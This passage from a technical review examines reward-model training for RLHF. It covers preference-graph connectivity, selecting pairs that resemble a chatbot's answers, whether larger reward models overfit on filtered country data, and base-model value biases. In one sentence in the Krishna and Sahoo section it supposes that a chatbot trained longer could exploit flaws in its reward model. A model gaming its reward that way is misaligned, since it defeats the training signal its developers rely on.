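A filter can preserve the proportions of a dataset and still do harm by removing the comparisons that link answers to one another. Suppose a prompt has four answers, and the training data compare A only with B and C only with D. The data then can't determine whether A is better than C, however many comparisons they contain. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B leaves the loss unchanged but can move them above C and D, which can change the order of four of the six pairs.

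Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. It compares two scoring rules, f and g, on the training pairs and on the answers that the model will be tested on:

λ = the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

[average of (f's margin − g's margin)² over training pairs] / [variance of f − g over test answers]

For several prompts, the variance is the average of the within-prompt variances. If two rules give almost the same margins on the training pairs but very different scores on the test answers, λ is close to zero. The training pairs then provide little information for choosing between the rules.

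For a single prompt with m answers that all matter equally in the test, λ equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which records how often each pair of answers meets. Three ways of spreading the comparisons over our four answers give these values:

| Share of comparisons | λ |
|---|---|
| One sixth for each of the six pairs | 2.67 |
| 49.5% A with B, 49.5% C with D, 1% B with C | 0.04 |
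| 50% A with B, 50% C with D | 0 |

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the learned margins. The bound is proportional to 1/λ, so it is about 67 times as high for the second arrangement as for the first. It typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a few comparisons between B and C could help more than many extra ones between A and B. A small error can reverse the ranking of two answers only if they are nearly equal in quality.

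One simulation with 16 possible answers compared different ways of choosing the losing answers. Connectivity and accuracy were both low at either extreme, when the losers were nearly always very bad answers or nearly always very good ones. Filters for clear or difficult preferences could lose coverage in a similar way if they leave only a few kinds of answer. However, high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. When the true margins were small, choosing comparisons to raise connectivity (λ) made no difference to accuracy.

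Pukdee and colleagues also tested the idea on real preference data. They froze the hidden representation of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained four linear heads on it, each using 10,000 pairs from a different data set. All four heads ranked the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. One of the reward models from Liu and colleagues supplied the labels for these test pairs.

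| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

Accuracy varied by eight points although all the sets had the same number of pairs. The two sets with the lowest connectivity, which both emphasise safety, also had the lowest accuracy. The Stanford set, drawn from Reddit discussions, had the highest connectivity but smaller margins, and its accuracy was second to UltraFeedback's.

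This fits the theory, but four data sets are too few to establish it. UltraFeedback had an advantage because it shares its source with the test set, and the sets also differ in how well their labels match those of the reward model that labelled the test pairs. Anthropic's data gave slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having larger margins and higher connectivity, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

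Calculating connectivity for the filtered country sets could show which kinds of answer the filter left out. For a linear head on a frozen representation, each comparison provides information about one direction in that representation. The OpenAssistant model's representation has 768 entries, and an average country kept about 740 pairs, so at least 28 directions would have no comparisons. The country models started from the general model's head, which already had a value for every direction, but the pairs could not correct all of those values.

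However, connectivity can't be used to find the main problem with the country sets. It depends only on which answers are paired, not on which answer won, so reversing every label would leave λ unchanged. A set of disagreements could cover every topic and style of answer and still produce a reward model that ranks answers wrongly.

### Choosing pairs that resemble the chatbot's answers

Coverage depends on what the reward model will have to judge, which in reinforcement learning is the chatbot's own answers. These answers change as the chatbot trains. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) tried to keep the reward model's training data close to the chatbot's current answers. They used GPT-2 medium, a language model with 345 million parameters, and about 75,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's data.

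Krishna and Sahoo had the chatbot answer the prompts in the preference data. They used a second model to represent the style of each answer as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the chatbot's answer was to the preferred and rejected answers. They selected 2,000 pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the chatbot. In a second round, they repeated the selection with the updated chatbot and trained the reward model further on the new pairs.

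They tried four filters. The first required both answers to resemble the chatbot's, the second only the rejected answer, and the third only the preferred answer. The fourth took half its pairs from the second filter and half from the third. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the resulting chatbots with others whose reward models had trained on random pairs. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 comparisons that the filtered version won.

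| Answers that had to resemble the chatbot's | Against 2,000 random pairs, round 1 | Round 2 | Against 75,000 pairs, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 55 | 38 | 41 |
| Half preferred, half rejected | 50 | 53 | 36 | 55 |
| Rejected | 53 | 57 | 37 | 55 |
| Preferred | 56 | 59 | 40 | 41 |

In the first round, three of the four filters did slightly better than random selection with the same number of pairs, winning 53% to 56% of comparisons. The margin of error with 1,000 comparisons is about three points, so the results for the preferred-answer filter (56%) and the filter that considered both answers (54%) are probably not due to chance, but the result for the rejected-answer filter (53%) may be. All four filters lost to the chatbot trained with 75,000 pairs, winning 36% to 40% of comparisons, so better selection did not make up for having less than 3% of the data.

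The second round looks better but is harder to interpret. By then the reward models had trained on two selections of 2,000 pairs, while the table still compares them with a model trained on only 2,000 random pairs. Against the 75,000-pair version, two filters rose to 55% and the other two stayed at 41%. Yet one of the two that stayed at 41%, the filter for preferred answers, did best against the random pairs. This inconsistency suggests that chance in training played a large part, and Krishna and Sahoo report no repeated runs.

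The results of the comparison with 75,000 pairs may also depend as much on how the chatbots were trained as on their reward models. One round of reinforcement learning took about 1.5 hours for the filtered versions and 56 hours for the large one, almost exactly the ratio of 2,000 to 75,000. So the larger version's chatbot also seems to have been trained on far more prompts, which could have helped it or led it to exploit flaws in its reward model.

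Two of these filters depended on which answer had won. Selecting pairs whose preferred answer resembles the chatbot's could teach a reward model to favour the chatbot's existing style, and selecting on the rejected answer could teach it the opposite. Yet both filters gave similar results against the random pairs. One possible reason is that the two answers in Anthropic's pairs are often very alike, as Shen and colleagues found, so when one resembles the chatbot's, the other often will too. Either filter would then select pairs largely regardless of which answer won, leaving the labels mostly undistorted.

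Krishna and Sahoo measured the chatbots' win rates, not the reward models' accuracy. A reward model trained this way might rank the current chatbot's answers well but become worse at judging other styles, which would matter once the chatbot changed. Choosing new pairs in each round reduces this risk. The two rounds shared between 51% and 71% of their selected prompts.

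## Whether larger reward models overfit more

In the country study, filtering with the weighted loss slightly helped the small OpenAssistant model but not Tülu 3, which has more than 40 times as many parameters. Oh and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3's larger size "may lead to overfitting when trained on fewer, filtered preferences", but they didn't test this, and the two models differ in much more than size. Studies that compare sizes within one model family mostly find that larger reward models predict preferences better, even after training on a few thousand pairs. Those studies used ordinary labels, however, and when the labels all contradict a general model, a larger model may do worse because it learns the wrong rule more thoroughly.

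### What the two models lost

The table shows how the average accuracy of each model changed, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training on all of a country's pairs.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs, plain loss | −15.25 | −23.75 |
| Filtered pairs, weighted | +0.60 | −1.50 |
| Filtered pairs, weighted, tuned | +1.30 | −1.07 |
| All pairs, inverse weights | −5.50 | −1.08 |

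The suggestion about size refers to filtering with the weighted loss, where the two models' changes in accuracy differ by only 2.1 points. This is weak evidence that size matters. Oh and colleagues got a different result with the same OpenAssistant settings in their threshold sweep, and using that result would turn the gain of 0.60 into a loss of 1.14. The comparison also uses four accuracies, each with a margin of error of about two points. If their errors were independent, the margin on the 2.1-point difference would be about four points.

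Tuning doesn't show whether larger reward models overfit more, either. The threshold and temperature came from sweeps with the OpenAssistant model, so nobody knows how well Tülu 3 would do with settings chosen for it.

Inverse weighting, which emphasises strong disagreements, reduced the small model's accuracy five times as much as the large model's. This suggests that larger models are not generally more vulnerable to unusual preferences, though the comparison is imperfect because the weights depend on the scale of each general model's scores.

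The gap under the plain loss is harder to dismiss, since Tülu 3 lost 8.5 points more than the OpenAssistant model. Part of this follows from its higher starting accuracy, which gave it more to lose from reversals. Suppose that Tülu 3 had reversed two thirds of its original rankings, roughly the share that the OpenAssistant models reversed. Its accuracy would have been

62.55 − 0.67 × (2 × 62.55 − 100) = 45.7%

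That is 17 points below the accuracy from training on all pairs, so starting accuracy explains only about two of the extra 8.5 points. If the reversals were unrelated to which answer the rater preferred, Tülu 3 must have reversed about 93% of its rankings to reach 39.11%. It seems to have followed the contradictory labels more completely than the small model did. If it had instead memorised incidental features of the training pairs, its accuracy would have been closer to 50%.

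### What differed besides size

Size is only one of several possible reasons for this more complete reversal.

| | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 184 million | 8 billion |
| Base language model | DeBERTa-v3-base, which reads a text in both directions | Llama 3.1, which reads from left to right |
| Accuracy before country training | 58.55% | 62.55% |
| Gain from training on all pairs | 3.57 points | 0.31 points |
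| Weights adjusted in training | apparently all | LoRA corrections only |
| Limit on training steps | 1,024 | 128, 256 or 1,024 |
| Share of pairs kept at a threshold of 0.5 | 41% | about 37%, judging by its errors on the test pairs |

Having fewer pairs probably does not explain why Tülu 3 overfitted. At the rates in the last row, an average country had about 740 pairs for the OpenAssistant model and 670 for Tülu 3, a difference of only about one tenth.

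The two filters also kept different pairs, because each used its own model's scores. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, only about four in ten of Tülu 3's training pairs would also be in the OpenAssistant set. The real overlap is probably larger, since both models' scores will tend to contradict careless labels. Still, any difference in the results could come from the data as easily as from the model.

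LoRA complicates the size comparison. If the corrections had rank 16 and covered every weight matrix in Tülu 3's layers, training would have adjusted about 42 million parameters, fewer than the small model has in total. The actual rank is unknown, so the count could be higher or lower. Verhoeven and colleagues review earlier research and conclude that models trained with LoRA and similar methods memorise less than fully trained models with the same performance. On that evidence, the training method should have made Tülu 3 less prone to overfitting.

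The small model also had enough capacity to memorise its filtered pairs. A linear head can generally fit any set of consistent rankings if it has at least as many entries as there are pairs. The OpenAssistant model's head has 768 entries, just enough for an average filtered set, and Tülu 3's has 4,096. Both models could therefore fit such a set by training the head alone. The unfiltered sets have about 1,800 pairs, and only Tülu 3's head has more entries than that, yet its accuracy didn't fall when it was trained on them.

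Oh and colleagues also don't say which learning rates produced the published results, though they tried the same three for both models. At a given rate, each update can change a large network's scores by more than a small one's, so a rate that suits one size may move another much further from its starting point.

### Differences inherited from the base model

Two reward models of similar size, trained on the same pairs, can still have different preferences, retained from the language models they started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama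 gave them to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, using the same preference pairs and settings for both to rule out differences in data. When they trained for two passes over 77,000 pairs, the gap between the models was widest at the start and narrowed only until about a third of the way through training. In runs with other amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. Even with that many pairs, a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two.

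A country's training set, with about 1,800 pairs before filtering, is far too small to remove these differences. Both general models in the country study had already trained on broad preference data, which may have weakened what they inherited from their base models. But those base models are much less alike than Gemma and Llama, and the earlier preference data also differed. These differences affect the filter too. If a general model scores independence too low, for example, its rankings will differ from those of more raters who favour independence, and the filter will then count those pairs as distinctive of the country.

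Using larger models wouldn't necessarily make such differences smaller. Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves by giving each word a score based on its probability p under Gemma and q under Llama:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

If Gemma gave "freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gave it 50%, the score would be the average probability times the natural log of the ratio, or 0.3 × ln 5 = 0.48. Multiplying by the average keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the comparison. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. These results concern language models, and the team didn't vary size when training reward models. But they show that researchers who compare a small model from one family with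 a large model from another can mistake a difference in origin for an effect of size.

### Larger models usually rank better

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. If these are percentage points, accuracy rose by about 11 points from the smallest model to the largest, and by about three from the smallest dataset to the largest.

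The larger models also did better on material unlike their training data. On summaries of news articles, a 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with people's choices 62.4% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate of agreement between people. When people made small improvements to a summary, the smaller model preferred the improved version 79.4% of the time and the larger one 82.8%. These gains would be hard to explain if the extra capacity had mainly gone into memorising the Reddit comparisons.

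Larger reward models improve less on PRISM. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues found, going from 184 million to 8 billion parameters should add nearly ten points, but the two country models trained on all pairs differed by only 0.74 points. Raj's PRISM reward models also gained less than one point per doubling of size. Inconsistent ratings probably limit how well a model of any size can do on this data set.

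The largest comparison of sizes comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass over the data and followed the loss on three kinds of test:

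- **Adversarial tests** contain answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or fluent text that misses the question. The loss fell steadily with more data at every size.
- **Objective tests** have a correct answer, for example in mathematics or programming. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all.
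- **Subjective tests** record which answer people or an AI judge liked better. More data didn't lower the loss at any size, and sometimes the loss rose. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

PRISM is closest to the subjective tests, so the strong results on the other tests may not carry over to it. Wang and colleagues propose that style, rather than overfitting, explains the rising loss. Their models relied less on length and formatting as model size and training data increased, while some of the subjective tests favour long, heavily formatted answers. When the team adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on two of the three subjective tests. More training data still brought no improvement, so style explains only part of the problem.

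### The same small data sets at two sizes

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on three smaller data sets, using the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models. This comes close to testing whether a larger model loses more accuracy when data are scarce, because both sizes were trained on the same pairs. The table gives style-adjusted accuracy, in per cent, for models without the StackExchange training. The last row is an average derived from the study's 18 reward model tests.

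| Test | 7,000 pairs, 7B | 7,000 pairs, 72B | 100,000 pairs, 7B | 100,000 pairs, 72B | 800,000 pairs, 7B | 800,000 pairs, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' votes on chatbot answers | 63.3 | 64.8 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Knowledge questions | 63.6 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics | 71.0 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 87.9 |
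| Helpfulness | 74.3 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| Average of 18 tests | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 82.0 |

With 7,000 pairs, the larger model still did better than the smaller one on 14 of the 18 tests and worse on three. Its average lead was 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 with 100,000 pairs and 3.4 with 800,000. A larger model may therefore benefit less from its size when it has little data, though the three sets also differ in content.

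The experiment is limited evidence about the country models for two reasons. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same source, which protects against overfitting at either model size. Their smallest set also had more than nine times as many pairs as an average filtered country set, and nobody had filtered it to keep labels that contradicted a model.

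*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each call for a particular style of answer. The eight models that produce scores in the usual way all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether larger models overfit more. Their accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 70.0%, a 20-point difference between models of nearly the same size. Tülu 3 scored 62.7%, and another reward model built on the same Llama model scored 68.0%.

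The only models that differ in size are the language models Zhou and Li prompted to act as judges. They report that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters beat a 7-billion-parameter judge by just 2.96 points, but the two used different scoring methods. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using the same method as the 235-billion-parameter model scored 57.8%, 12 points below the larger model. These judges weren't trained on preference pairs for the task, so the result reflects general ability and doesn't show whether larger reward models overfit more.

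### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Model size could also affect how much training on one kind of preference harms performance on another. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a natural pair to test, because an answer that helps with a dangerous request scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model only on harmlessness comparisons, and it averaged below 50% on general benchmarks, but they didn't repeat that run at several sizes.

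The labels in the smallest data set in Wang and colleagues' experiment were ratings of helpfulness. After training on it, the larger model was 3.4 points better than the smaller one at judging helpfulness and 3.3 points worse at judging harmlessness. We would expect this if the larger model learned to judge helpfulness more fully at the expense of harmlessness.

Other safety tests fit that account less well. On RewardBench's safety questions, the larger model scored 92.0% and the smaller one 90.7%. RM-Bench, another benchmark, separates questions that only sound dangerous from those that a chatbot should refuse. The larger model scored 95.5% on the questions that only sound dangerous and the smaller one 90.5%, while both scored 99.7% on those that a chatbot should refuse. After training on 800,000 pairs, the larger model was 5.4 points better at rewarding answers to innocent questions but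 1.8 points worse at rewarding refusals.

The larger models thus seem to lean further towards answering, which helps on some safety tests and hurts on others. We can't tell from the data whether narrow training caused this. Testing it would require training the same two models on helpfulness pairs alone, on harmlessness pairs alone and on several mixtures of the same total size. If size protects against narrow training, the larger model should lose less performance on the goal missing from its training data.

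### A larger model's memory for PRISM

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their memorisation study of PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family as their original 1-billion-parameter one. To save computing time, they used fewer training runs, so each pair was in the training set for eight runs and left out for two.

The larger model gave slightly higher probabilities than the smaller one to the raters' choices on pairs it had trained on, but did little better on pairs it hadn't. Its memorisation scores were therefore slightly higher. The scores for individual pairs were strongly correlated between the two models, and the same features predicted them.

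This result is the most direct support for the idea that larger reward models memorise more, and it comes from the country study's data set. But the effect was small, and memorising more didn't make the larger model worse on new pairs. The team had also chosen long training runs to bring out memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues say the result can't support conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

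### How three effects can occur together

A larger model can memorise more, generalise better and learn the bias from a misleading filter more completely, all at the same time, because these effects involve different parts of what the training labels contain. Some labels reflect accidents, such as one rater's odd click, and a larger model has more capacity to memorise them. The labels also contain patterns that hold for new pairs, and a larger language model has usually learned better features for detecting these. If a filter has made the labels consistently contradict a general model, that contradiction also holds for new pairs that pass the filter, so a model that is better at learning patterns will learn it too.

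In an invented example, a general model agrees with a country's raters on 60% of pairs. A small and a large version each train in two separate runs, once on a random subset of the country's pairs and once on a subset of the same size containing only pairs where the general model and the raters disagree. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Training pairs | New disagreements | New agreements | All new pairs |
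|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, small model | 78 | 30 | 82 | 61 |
| Random subset, large model | 92 | 34 | 86 | 65 |
| Disagreements only, small model | 85 | 65 | 35 | 47 |
| Disagreements only, large model | 99 | 92 | 8 | 42 |

On the random subset, the gap in accuracy between training pairs and new pairs is 27 points for the large model and 17 for the small one, so the large model has memorised more. It is also four points more accurate on new pairs. After training on disagreements, the large model's accuracy is seven points lower on new pairs that pass the filter than on training pairs, compared with 20 points for the small model. The large model can fit the training pairs with little memorisation because reversing the general model's choice explains nearly every label. Its lower overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is therefore not evidence of overfitting.

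The *WorldPM* training runs suggest why removing agreements may especially hurt a capable model. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then improved slowly on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. The models had to learn something better than length to rank these exceptions correctly, and larger models ended up relying on length less. If a filter removes every exception to a crude rule, a larger model has no pairs on which to use that advantage.

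With better data, a larger model can also benefit from harder preference pairs. Gao and colleagues' larger chatbots, for example, made use of harder pairs than their smaller ones could. A filtering cut-off that works for a small model may therefore be too strict or too loose for a large one.

### An experiment that would isolate size

A proper test requires reward models from one family that differ only in size. Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series would be a convenient starting point, since it includes reward models built on several sizes of Qwen3 and trained on the same kind of preference data. The country sets are so small that training on them would take little compute at any of these sizes.

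All the models should train on the same pairs, selected by one fixed filter. The filter could use scores from a reward model outside the series. However, the models being tested would already rank some of the kept pairs correctly, and larger ones might do so more often. A second set of runs, in which each model's own scores select its training pairs, as in the country study, would show how much of any size effect comes from the change in data.

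Each size would also need a random subset with as many pairs as the filtered one and the same number of training steps. The harm from filtering at a given size is then

harm = accuracy after training on the random subset − accuracy after training on the filtered subset

If this difference grows with model size, selection hurts larger models more. If accuracy also falls with size on the random subset, having too few pairs hurts them.

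Researchers should tune the learning rate, the number of steps and any LoRA settings separately for each model size, with the same number of tuning runs per size. They should choose the settings using unfiltered preference pairs from people who are in neither the training set nor the test set.

Overall accuracy alone isn't enough to tell the possible causes apart, so the experiment needs all four kinds of test pair. The next table shows how accuracy after filtered training should change as models get larger.

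| What larger models do more of | Training pairs | New pairs that pass the filter | All new pairs from the country | New pairs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise accidents | rises | falls | falls towards 50% | falls towards 50% |
| Reverse the general ranking | rises | rises | falls below 50% | falls below 50% |
| Forget earlier abilities | little change | little change | little change | falls towards 50% |

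Only the first row would confirm that larger models overfit more in the strict sense. Larger general models will usually start out more accurate, so reversing their original rankings at the same rate as smaller models would lower their accuracy by more points. Researchers should therefore also report each model's reversal rate, separately for pairs on which its original ranking agreed with the rater and pairs on which it didn't.

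Together, the seven countries' test sets are large enough to detect the 8.5-point difference between model sizes seen under the plain loss, but probably not the 2.1-point difference that prompted the suggestion about Tülu 3. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many test pairs, preferably from new raters, because more pairs from the same ten or so raters per country would add much less information.
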